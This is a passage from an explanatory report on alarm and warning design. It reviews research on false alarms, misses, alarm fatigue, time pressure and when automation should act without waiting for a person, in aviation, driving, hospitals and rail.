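All of these calculations need a false alarm rate, which is hard to define for conflict alerts. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, examined the accuracy of Conflict Probe for the FAA. They used engineers' tests on about 17,000 encounters in recorded traffic around Washington, with the flight times shifted to create enough conflicts. An encounter meant that two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other, and a conflict meant that they came within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet.

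The best version of the tool was right on 96% of encounters, but the figure fell to 19% when Rein and colleagues stopped giving it credit for correct silence. Most encounters, such as two aircraft 24 miles apart, are of no interest to a controller, and the tool does nothing useful by staying silent about them. Counting them raises overall accuracy and lowers the false alarm rate, and a wider definition of an encounter would improve both figures further without changing any alerts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure whenever failures are rare. In the worked example, a detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time.

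Predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, avoids this problem because it is calculated only from the alerts. Improvements to the software and settings raised it from about 10% to 20%, which cut the number of false alerts for each true one from nine to four. But predictive value also depends on the base rate, and the engineers had created extra conflicts, so it could well be different in live traffic.

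Rein and colleagues also estimated the accuracy at which an imperfect aid starts to help people. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the break-even point was about 65% correct (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). Conflict Probe is well above or well below this range, depending on how its accuracy is counted. Only one of the 12 studies was about air traffic control, and most of the participants were not experts. Experienced controllers already perform well without help, so an aid can improve their work less and disrupt it more.

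Near misses complicate the scoring further, because a controller would probably want to watch two aircraft that pass just over 5 miles apart. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, describes a way to count an event as partly a signal. When the engineers scored Conflict Probe this way, its best predictive value was 35% instead of 20%.

An alert can also be correct but useless. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 real conflict alerts. Controllers made no response to 62% of those in en-route airspace and 44% of those around airports, and none of these cases led to an official error. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the alerts were a nuisance, meaning that they met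 the system's criteria but gave the controller no useful information. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because a controller who looks at an alert and decides that no action is needed has still used it. The sample included only alerts, so it can't show how many conflicts the system missed.

### Alarms that show how likely a failure is

A graded or likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds, each with its own signal, such as a caution or a warning, so it keeps some of the information that an ordinary alarm discards.

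Suppose the machine in the example gives a warning at the "high" threshold in the table and a caution for weaker evidence that still meets its present threshold. In a million occasions there would be about 1,700 warnings, 42% of them true, and about 49,000 cautions, 0.5% of them true. A person could stop other work for a warning and glance at a gauge for a caution. But about a quarter of the real failures would produce only a caution, so a person who ignored cautions would miss those failures.

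The experiments on graded alarms disagree. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that graded alarms helped people respond to alerts when a second task was difficult, with no effect on the second task. St. John and Manes (2002) found that they improved accuracy in a visual search, though the participants had nothing else to do. Wickens and Colcombe, who describe both studies, found no overall benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one. In their first experiment, the three-level alert sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard, nearly the reverse of the 1988 result. It was also slightly less sensitive than the two-level alert (a *d′* of about 1.15 against 1.33), which put it at a slight disadvantage. In Colcombe's dissertation experiments, graded alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold.

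Conflict Probe is a graded alarm, with red alerts for predicted conflicts and yellow ones for less certain cases. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tested it with eight controllers. The controllers performed better when the tool appeared on the main radar display, but they found the many yellow alerts in the older version annoying and distracting. Willems and colleagues favoured showing only red alerts, although the controllers also wanted some information about near-conflicts. Technical faults made the alerts less reliable than the researchers had intended, which may have made the yellow ones look worse.

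How a system presents the likelihood also matters. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 people control simulated drones and look for threats in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Some were told the detector's predictive values, some its overall accuracy, and some its hit rate and its rate of correct silence. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower. Du and colleagues argue that hit rates are hard to use because few people are good at combining them with the base rate. For example, if threats occur 1% of the time and a detector is right 95% of the time whether or not there is a threat, only 16% of its alarms are true.

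Showing the predictive value spares the operator this calculation, but someone still has to know the base rate. If failures become ten times rarer, the warning that was true 42% of the time in the example will be true only about 7% of the time, and a display that still shows 42% will mislead the operator.

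## How do people react to alarms that are often wrong, or to silence that is?

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it stays silent, and an operator may trust one of these signals more than the other. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer drew attention to this difference in 2001. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert.

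An ideal operator would decide whether to respond to alarms (compliance) based on the share of alarms that are true, and whether to trust silence (reliance) based on the share of silences that are right. False alarms mainly lower the first share, and misses mainly lower the second. We would therefore expect false alarms to make people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, and misses to make people check for failures themselves and do their other work less well as a result.

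In the worked example, nearly all alarms are false, but there is almost never a failure when no alarm sounds. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt any particular alarm and almost no reason to check the gauges when none sounds.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. In the worked example, where about 2% of alarms are true, an operator who did this would answer about 2% of them. Unless the operator could tell which alarms were true, about 98% of the failures that the machine caught would get no response. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be harmful even when people judge an alarm's accuracy correctly.

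### False alarms and misses in the same experiment

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and missed failures have separate effects. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge. The system failed when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the permitted range changed every 30 seconds.

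One group had no help and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on only 60% of trials. One gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The participants knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
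| The same, when a true alarm sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses had the predicted effect. People whose alarm often missed failures still responded to it as quickly as people with a perfect alarm, so their compliance did not fall. They also watched the gauge closely enough to report 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. As a result, they did worse on the joystick task, with an average error of 182, compared with 98 to 131 in the groups with no alarm or a perfect one.

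False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. People took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as they did with the perfect alarm, probably because they were checking the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms as real, and they did worse on the gauge task than people with no alarm.

False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the prediction. The alarm in this group never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while the alarm was silent. But their joystick error in those periods was 243, higher than in the group whose alarm missed most failures, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms were worse than misses for the gauge task and roughly as bad or worse for the joystick task.

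Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Frequent sounds may be distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system, including their trust in its silence. Or people may look at the gauge in advance so that they are ready to judge the next alarm. This last reason is quite plausible because the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so participants could expect it and had good reason to look early. An alarm for a rare failure is silent nearly all the time and gives people much less reason to look early.

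Other experiments mostly agree that false alarms chiefly affect how people respond to alarms, while misses chiefly affect how much they rely on silence. They differ over how much each kind of error also affects the other response, and some have found that misses make people slightly less likely to respond to alarms.

### When more false alarms help

The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments steered better and were better at telling conflicts from harmless encounters when their alert had a low threshold, which seems to contradict the gauge experiment. Twelve pilots used a conflict alert that was right 75% of the time, with 10 false alarms and 10 misses in every 80 encounters. Another twelve used a lower-threshold alert that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group distinguished conflicts much better (a *d′* of 3.38 against 1.89), and their average steering error was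 245 instead of 274.

Wickens and Colcombe found a small cry-wolf effect. When steering was easy, the pilots with more false alarms took up to a second longer to respond to conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe think the delay may have helped, because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer. They could not fully explain the size of the gain, though, since the two alerts were about equally sensitive.

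When the threshold was lowered, the share of alerts that were true fell only slightly, from about 78% in the first experiment to about 70% in the second, while the share of silences that were right rose from 71% to more than 80%. The pilots had more reason to ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent and only slightly less reason to believe the alert when it went off. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, only 56% of the alarms were true in the group with false alarms, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

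### What one missed alert does

A reliable alert creates a different danger, because people stop watching for the failure themselves. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, showed how quickly this can happen. Twenty students drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but cannot brake hard enough for an emergency stop. Each student did 17 drives of about three minutes. When the car ahead braked sharply, the student had to brake too.

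The first three drives had no alert. In the next seven, an alert sounded as soon as the car ahead braked sharply. The alert failed to sound in the eleventh drive.

| | Average time to start braking |
|---|---|
| No alert (drive 3) | 1.62 s |
| Correct alert (drive 10) | 1.29 s |
| Missed alert (drive 11) | 2.63 s |

Drivers responded a third of a second faster with a working alert than with no alert, but a full second slower when the alert missed. At 30 km/h, a car travels more than 8 metres in that second. The drives without an alert came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain the delay after the miss.

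For half of the students, the alert failed again in the twelfth drive. They had taken 3.25 seconds to brake after the first miss but took only 1.73 seconds after the second, about the same as with no alert. The other ten students, whose drives had been identical up to the first miss, must have averaged about 2.0 seconds after it. The size of the first delay is therefore uncertain, since it varies a lot between such small groups.

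The miss also changed how the students used the alert. Before it, 15 of their 27 recorded comments described relying on the alert to judge the situation. Afterwards only 6 of 28 did, and 20 described judging for themselves and using the alert as confirmation. But their trust ratings recovered quickly once the alert worked again. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that designers should not expect one miss to make drivers permanently vigilant, and that cars need a technical backup.

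### Is an alarm below 70% accuracy worse than none?

According to a widely cited rule, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and in which direction. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

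Rein and colleagues checked this in 2012 and got the 65% figure described earlier. They dropped 7 of the 16 original studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added 3 others. They also measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. Accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. The share of alarms that were true had no reliable relationship with the benefit.

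The new figure is also fragile, because only 2 of the 12 studies showed any harm from an aid, and without them there would be no break-even point to estimate. Both came from the group that included Dixon and Wickens, and one was the gauge experiment. The effect of an aid also depended heavily on the task. Aids that were right 67% of the time greatly helped people who were only searching for targets on a screen, while aids that were right 64% of the time hurt people flying a simulated drone who had several jobs at once.

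Two later experiments suggest that the break-even point depends on how good people are without help. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones by length. Working alone, they had a *d′* of 1.8, equivalent to being right about 81% of the time. Half of them then got an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their *d′* fell to 1.6. They would have done better to ignore the aid, but they followed it to some extent.

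The other half got an aid that was right 90% of the time. Their *d′* rose to 2.5 if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without that feedback it rose only to 2.0, which was not a significant improvement. Even with feedback, they did slightly worse than the aid would have done alone. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to explain why people ignore good advice, but the students' confidence did not predict how they used the aids. The researchers suspect that people given an assistant feel they should both use it and contribute something themselves, however good or bad the assistant is.

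In the second experiment, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images. They were right 70% of the time in their first block of unaided trials and 84% in a later one. With an aid that was right 83% of the time, they scored 81% or 82%. Most or all of the apparent gain over the first block came from practice. Compared with the later block, the aid didn't help, and people's sensitivity was significantly lower when it was set to give more false alarms.

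The participants did not ignore the mine detection aid when it gave more false alarms, as a cry-wolf effect would predict. Those who did not know its false alarm rate even became more willing to report a mine when the rate was high. Those who knew the rate changed their threshold for reporting a mine less, and they trusted the aid more. However, at least 79% of the aid's alarms were correct even at the higher false alarm rate.

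The rule also works poorly when failures are rare, because it relies on overall accuracy. The machine in the worked example easily passes the 70% test, although nearly all of its alarms are false. In most of the experiments behind the rule, failures were common enough to avoid this problem.

### Warnings for drivers and detectors for trains

Recent experiments on driving suggest that people tolerate late or missing warnings better than false ones. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to report as fast as possible which side of the road a hazard was on. In one part of the experiment, a fifth of the clips had no warning, and in the others beeps began between half a second before the hazard and a tenth of a second after it. The beeps sped up responses at every timing. The earliest ones saved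 about 0.4 seconds, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

In a second experiment with 48 new drivers, half of the clips contained no hazard, so the beeps could be false alarms. Even warnings that were right 80% of the time no longer helped people detect hazards. Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers ignored the warnings. False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because drivers in the first experiment knew that every clip contained a hazard, while those in the second had to decide whether there was one.

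Some simulator studies have found that warnings still speed up braking when more than 20% are false. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter more than the rate. Drivers in several of the simulator studies had eight or fewer, while those in their own study had at least 20 in one session. Drivers also mind an unnecessary warning less if they can see a reason for it, such as a car ahead that slows sharply and then turns off the road.

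Warnings can help on real roads even though most are unnecessary. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported crashes, which found that cars with forward collision warnings crashed less often. In data from everyday driving, only a small share of warnings involved a near-collision. Drivers may use the warnings better on the road than in a laboratory because the warnings are spread over months, or because drivers who distrust the system can switch it off.

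People may also judge errors differently from how they react to them. In an experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. The average rating out of 100 was 95.1 when the AI made no errors, 78.8 when it wrongly highlighted an object and 65.3 when it missed a person.

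The low rating for misses depended mainly on danger. Missing someone on the track just ahead of the train was rated 38.3, while missing someone far away and off the track was rated 80.1. When Müller compared only errors off the track, misses were rated worse than false alarms only if they were close to the train. Participants gave these ratings even though they had been clearly told that the AI's job was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger. They were apparently rating how well it would prevent collisions.

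This differs from the gauge experiment, where false alarms did more harm. One reason may be that both kinds of error were easy to see in the train images, whereas a missed reading on a difficult gauge can go unnoticed. Another may be that the participants only rated the AI, so they did not have to stop work to check its false alarms, and no real train braked because of them.

### Hospitals and air traffic control

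In hospitals, the cry-wolf effect is usually called alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and many of these alarms need no response because the reading is wrong or the change is harmless.

Bonafide and colleagues studied video of 36 nurses over 210 hours in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to that patient's next alarm when no clinician was in the room. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study didn't manipulate the alarms, and nurses whose patients set off many of them may have been slower because they were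 busier.

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, but the best-known field study found no cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts at American en-route centres, which control aircraft between airports. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, as Allendoerfer and colleagues also found.

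The difference may come from what the person can see. Controllers watch the same radar picture the alert uses, so they often know about a conflict already and can dismiss a false alert at a glance. A nurse in the corridor has much less information and has to walk to the room to check. If this explanation is right, the controllers' good record gives little reassurance about alarms in places where checking is slow, or about conflicts they would not have noticed themselves.

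### When each kind of error does more harm

The experiments differ widely in how far people could trust the alarm and its silence. The table gives both figures for the main comparisons.

| | True alarms | Correct silences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 56% | 100% | Slower and less accurate than no alarm |
| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 100% | 56% | No clear change in detection, but more joystick error |
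| Wickens and Colcombe, equal errors | 78% | 71% | Worse at both tasks than with the lower threshold |
| Wickens and Colcombe, four false alarms per miss | About 70% | Over 80% | Better at both tasks than with equal errors |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, weaker aid | 70% | 70% | Worse than no aid |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, better aid | 90% | 90% | Better than no aid, but only with feedback |
| Song and Wolfe, better warning | 80% | 80% | No benefit |

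No single percentage separates helpful alarms from harmful ones. An alarm that was true 70% of the time helped the pilots, who were also steering, but hurt the students sorting products, who had nothing else to do and sorted better than the aid did.

False alarms do more harm when there are many, when checking each one takes time or interrupts other work, and when people can't see why the alarm sounded. They do less harm when people can check at a glance, as controllers often can. The experiments are not much of a guide when most alarms are false, as is usual for rare failures, because in nearly all the experiments at least half of the alarms were true. The hospital study, which is closer to that situation, found slower responses.

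Misses do more harm when a reliable alarm has led people to stop checking, and when there is too little time to recover. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because making an alarm more reliable can leave people less prepared for a miss. Song and Wolfe describe a 2019 driving simulator study by Fu and colleagues in which drivers whose collision system gave false alarms learned not to depend on it, and coped better when it later missed a hazard than drivers whose system had been perfect.

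## How does a shortage of time change the answer?

A response that comes too late counts as a miss. A shortage of time therefore adds misses to the expected-value calculation, mostly for the person, because people usually take longer to respond than machines.

### The time budget

The time available has to cover noticing the failure, diagnosing it, choosing a response and acting, as well as the time the equipment takes to react. It varies widely, even within transport. Most of the figures in this table come from Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*.

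| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Engine failure just before V1 | 1–2 seconds to decide and start stopping |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds before impact |
| Advice to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15–35 seconds before the closest approach |
| Ground-proximity warning in an airliner | 20–30 seconds before a possible impact, after a milder caution at 40–60 seconds |

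The last three rows give the time until a collision, which is longer than the time available to respond. An airliner takes time to change its path, which is presumably why pilots get only five seconds to begin a climb when the other aircraft may still be 35 seconds away.

Suppose a person notices a share 1 − *m* of failures and responds in time to a share *t* of those. Then

effective miss rate = 1 − (1 − *m*) × *t*

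In the worked example the person notices 80% of failures. If only one in eight of those responses comes in time, the person misses 90% of failures, and with false alarms at 100 the expected cost rises from 3.00 to 10.0 per occasion. The machine, at its original threshold, still costs 5.20. Having no detector at all also costs 10, so the few failures this person catches are worth only about as much as the person's false alarms cost. The machine becomes the better choice long before that point, once fewer than about 73% of the person's responses come in time. (At its best threshold for these costs, the machine was cheaper from the start.)

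The value of *t* depends on what the person was doing beforehand. In the braking experiment with 20 students, the average driver would have met a two-second limit while the alert worked but missed it when the alert unexpectedly failed.

### The takeoff decision

Inagaki's model of an engine failure during takeoff shows how the answer changes as the time to respond shrinks. He assumed that the sensor sometimes gives a false alert, and that a pilot who gets an alert may judge it correct, judge it false or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates either trusts the alert and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as sound.

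A wrong or late decision leads to one of three losses. The pilot may abandon the takeoff for no reason, or may continue when the aircraft should have stopped and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. In the worst case, the pilot tries to stop after V1 and runs off the end of the runway. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert for an automatic system, a trusting pilot and a distrusting pilot.

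| When the alert comes | Who can start stopping before V1 | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Depends on the situation |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Computer |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to think and can dismiss some false alerts, whereas a computer that obeys the sensor abandons the takeoff at every alert. In the last row, neither can start braking in time, so the right response is to continue even if the engine really has failed. Checking whether the alert is true is then pointless, and a pilot who tries may brake too late.

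In the third row, only a computer could still stop the aircraft in time. But when the evidence is poor, the computer is not always the better choice, presumably because it would also brake hard from high speed for a false alert.

In all four rows, a hesitating pilot who distrusts the alert has an expected loss no higher than one who trusts it. This is surprising at speeds far below V1, where stopping is easy. The reason may be that, in the model, wrongly continuing leads to nothing worse than an emergency landing. A real aircraft that loses an engine far below V1 may not have enough runway left to take off, so I would not read the first row as advice to ignore alerts at low speed.

 

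Inagaki also showed, within the model, that conventional warnings, which leave the pilot to interpret the alert, do not effectively reduce overruns. Inagaki proposed a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead. With that display, the pilot's expected loss equals the computer's even in the last row, so in theory the pilot could keep authority throughout.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999 with a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. In one mode, the person had full authority. In the other, the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it calculated that a person could no longer begin to abort before V1. A new display helped people decide correctly, but some people with full authority still overran the runway. There were no overruns when the computer could take over.

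The model predicted that the display would be enough, so it probably overestimates how reliably people obey a clear instruction in a second or so. The experiment is weaker evidence for automation in general, because the computer only kept the aircraft doing what it was already doing, which was correct anyway if the alert was false. An automatic system that has to start something drastic, such as shutting down a plant, can do much more harm by acting wrongly.

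### Changing who is in charge

The takeoff scheme is an example of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation according to set criteria. The idea goes back to a 1974 US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in cockpits, where researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted with each other. Rouse later described the resulting insight that in many situations either one could do a task acceptably, so designers did not need to assign it permanently to one of them.

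For urgent failures, the simplest trigger for changing who responds is a critical event, such as an engine-failure alert. The Aegis combat system on warships has one mode in which the operator must press the fire button and another that defends the ship automatically when an attack leaves too little time for a person to act.

A system can also react to the operator. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes adaptive automation as changing the degree of automation in real time, in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. This suits gradual changes such as tiredness. But performance drops only after the operator has needed help, which is too late when only two seconds are available. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a 2026 review, adds that even a credible measurement of someone's state does not by itself predict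 harm or justify an intervention.

Operators could instead decide for themselves when to hand over a task. Rouse objected that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for asking. The experiments that Inagaki reviews partly support him. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed a set of tasks more efficiently if they chose when to automate one of them. Harris and colleagues (1994) found that this choice might be less useful when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly, as in an emergency. In an earlier study by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, tired people were less likely to switch on the automation when they were supposed to.

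Switching control between a person and a machine can itself cause problems. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that switching too often disrupted performance. A handover can also create an emergency. Inagaki once drove on expressways around Tokyo with a system that helped keep the car in its lane, gripping the wheel like a very tense driver. Based on his steering, the system classified him as not taking part, announced that it would hand steering back to him, and did so. He heard a voice but did not catch the words, so at the next mild curve he expected the car to steer, and it went straight across the lane boundary.

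*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, a 2026 paper on ships in confined waters, describes a system with five modes. It can simply inform the operator, recommend an action, act by itself under supervision, step in to protect the ship, or leave control to a person. Which one it picks depends on the risk that would remain, the demand on the operator and a penalty for switching modes. The initial weight on risk is five times the weight on switching, and the system normally stays in a mode for at least two decision cycles. This minimum stay prevents rapid switching but uses up some of the time available to respond.

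### Warning, waiting or acting at once

At level 6 of automation, the computer gives the person time to veto an action before carrying it out, which delays the response. At level 7, it acts first and tells the person afterwards, which can leave them confused about what is happening. In 1997 Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed level 6.5, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and does it immediately. This is as fast as level 7 but less likely to surprise the person.

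Inagaki and colleagues compared this level with slower alternatives in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. Two cars travel at 100 km/h, one behind the other, and the front car suddenly brakes at 0.4 g (four tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). The cruise control can normally brake at only 0.2 g. It starts doing so after half a second and detects a second later that this won't be enough. It then does one of three things:

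- sounds an alert and leaves the braking to the driver (level 4)
- sounds an alert and brakes at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded within two seconds (level 6)
- sounds an alert and brakes at 0.4 g at once (level 6.5)

The simulated drivers start out vigilant, then become one step less vigilant after a run of slowdowns that the car handles perfectly and one step more vigilant after a slowdown that brings them alarmingly close to the car in front. A vigilant driver brakes about 1.5 seconds after the alert, a relaxed one after 2 seconds and a complacent one after 3 seconds. Some complacent drivers panic and do nothing useful, and drivers in the least vigilant state do not respond at all.

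Each trip had 100 ordinary slowdowns before the emergency. The table shows the collisions in 5,000 trips for drivers who lost a step of vigilance after ten perfect slowdowns in a row.

| Share of slowdowns that alarmed the driver | Distance between cars | Alert only | Brake after 2 seconds | Brake at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 m | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 50 m | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 80 m | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
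| 10% | 50 m | 1,478 | 1,280 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 m | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50 m | 41 | 36 | 0 |

Waiting two seconds was harmless at 80 metres but nearly useless at 50 metres. With these speeds and braking rates, the automatic brake has to start within about 5 seconds of the alert at 80 metres and about 1.9 seconds at 50 metres. At 50 metres, the two-second wait therefore failed by about a metre, and braking after 1.8 seconds would have prevented every collision in the table.

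Inagaki and colleagues doubted that shortening the wait would solve the problem, because a person may not be able to hear an alert, understand it and act within one second. In their model, the slowest vigilant driver needs 1.65 seconds. Below about 47 metres, waiting that long before braking is too late, so the system can no longer give even vigilant drivers a fair chance to veto. Below about 27 metres, even braking at once is too late.

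Another reason the simulation favours immediate braking is that its system never mistakes a harmless situation for an emergency, so the results don't include unnecessary emergency stops, which could cause rear-end collisions. The simulated drivers are also unusually bad at responding to alerts. If nothing alarmed them, all of them stopped responding by the end of the trip, whereas the students in the braking experiment responded faster after seven drives with a working alert.

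A slow automatic backup could be worse than none if drivers relax because they expect the car to save them. In the simulation, at 50 metres and with 10% of slowdowns alarming, drivers who lost vigilance faster had 1,280 collisions with automatic braking after two seconds. Drivers who took twice as long to lose vigilance had 19 with an alert alone. Braking at once gave no collisions in either group.

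### Must a person have the final say?

Billings and Woods set out the principle of human-centred automation, and there are good reasons for it. Computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and if a computer can take control on its own, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work. The law may also require a person to be in charge. For example, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

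Inagaki has argued since at least 1995 against treating the principle as absolute. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) gives a probabilistic analysis that allows for operators who distrust warnings or misread the situation. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied time-critical faults in process control and also supported letting the automation take control without a human command in highly critical situations.

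The fullest reply is Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They consider a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that its own driver is not. The computer can either warn the driver or brake. Both depend on the computer recognising the danger and recognising that the driver is not acting, but a warning works only if the driver also responds in time:

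chance that a warning prevents the accident = chance that the computer recognises both × chance that the driver responds in time

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver responding in time, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, even if the computer makes mistakes. For example, if the computer recognises both conditions 94% of the time and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, a warning prevents about 75% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

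This does not yet show that braking is better overall. As Inagaki and Sheridan point out, the computer is equally likely to intervene wrongly in either case, but wrong braking does more harm than a wrong warning. In the terms of the expected-value calculation, automatic action is better than a warning when

*p* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*) × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*F* of acting − *F* of warning)

where *r* is the share of true warnings that get a response in time. With the machine from the worked example, suppose that a false warning costs 10 and an unnecessary automatic action costs 100. Automatic action is then better if people respond in time to fewer than about 54% of true warnings. As the time budget shrinks, *r* falls and the case for automatic action gets stronger. But if failures are rare enough or wrong actions harmful enough, a warning is still better even when people usually respond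 too late.

Another advantage of automatic action is that the computer can wait longer before deciding. A warning has to come early enough for a person to react, so the computer must give it on weaker evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan note that collecting evidence until the last possible moment reduces wrong interventions but makes a warning harder to use.

A person with full authority to act may have only a second to do so, and it may be unfair to hold them responsible for a failure they had no time to prevent. But people can also make the wrong choice when they have enough time. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended, as its collision-avoidance system advised, and the other also descended although its system had told it to climb. Before removing pilots' choice to disregard the advice, a designer would need to know how often they are right to do so,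 which one accident cannot show.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which the computer made no errors, automatic action was more effective than warnings when drivers disregarded the warnings. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

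Trust also depends on how reliable the machine is. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied how people rated automation that could take safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust did not fall when the automation was perfectly reliable, but tended to fall when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. Real systems are never perfectly reliable, so designers should expect some operators to resist automatic action even when it is justified. Itoh and colleagues concluded that operators need to understand the situation to accept automatic action.

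The argument is similar in computing. In *On the theory of system administration*, Burgess (2000) says administrators disagree about whether to automate repairs to computer systems or keep a person in control. He compares automatic repair to the immune system, which is faster and more capable than a doctor when its built-in response is enough. When that response is not enough, a doctor can compensate. The analogy supports using both, but Burgess acknowledges that the existence of immune systems doesn't prove that the arrangement is optimal.

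One compromise is to let the machine act but allow the person to override it. For lane changes, Inagaki and Sheridan describe a steering wheel that becomes slightly stiffer when a change looks dangerous, though the driver can still push through. This prevents fewer accidents than blocking the change completely, because it works only if the driver gives up the attempt. The person also needs enough time to override the machine. A driver can push harder on a stiff wheel almost at once, but a pilot one second from V1 has no time to work out that the computer is wrong.

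## Have automatic responses to urgent failures worked in service?

The case for automatic action in the last few seconds rests largely on models and simulators, whose designers decide how reliable the machine is and how people behave. Systems in service are a harder test. Three hazards are especially useful for comparison because each has one system that warns a person and another that acts automatically.

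| Hazard | System that warns | System that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground | Ground-proximity warning in airliners | Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters |
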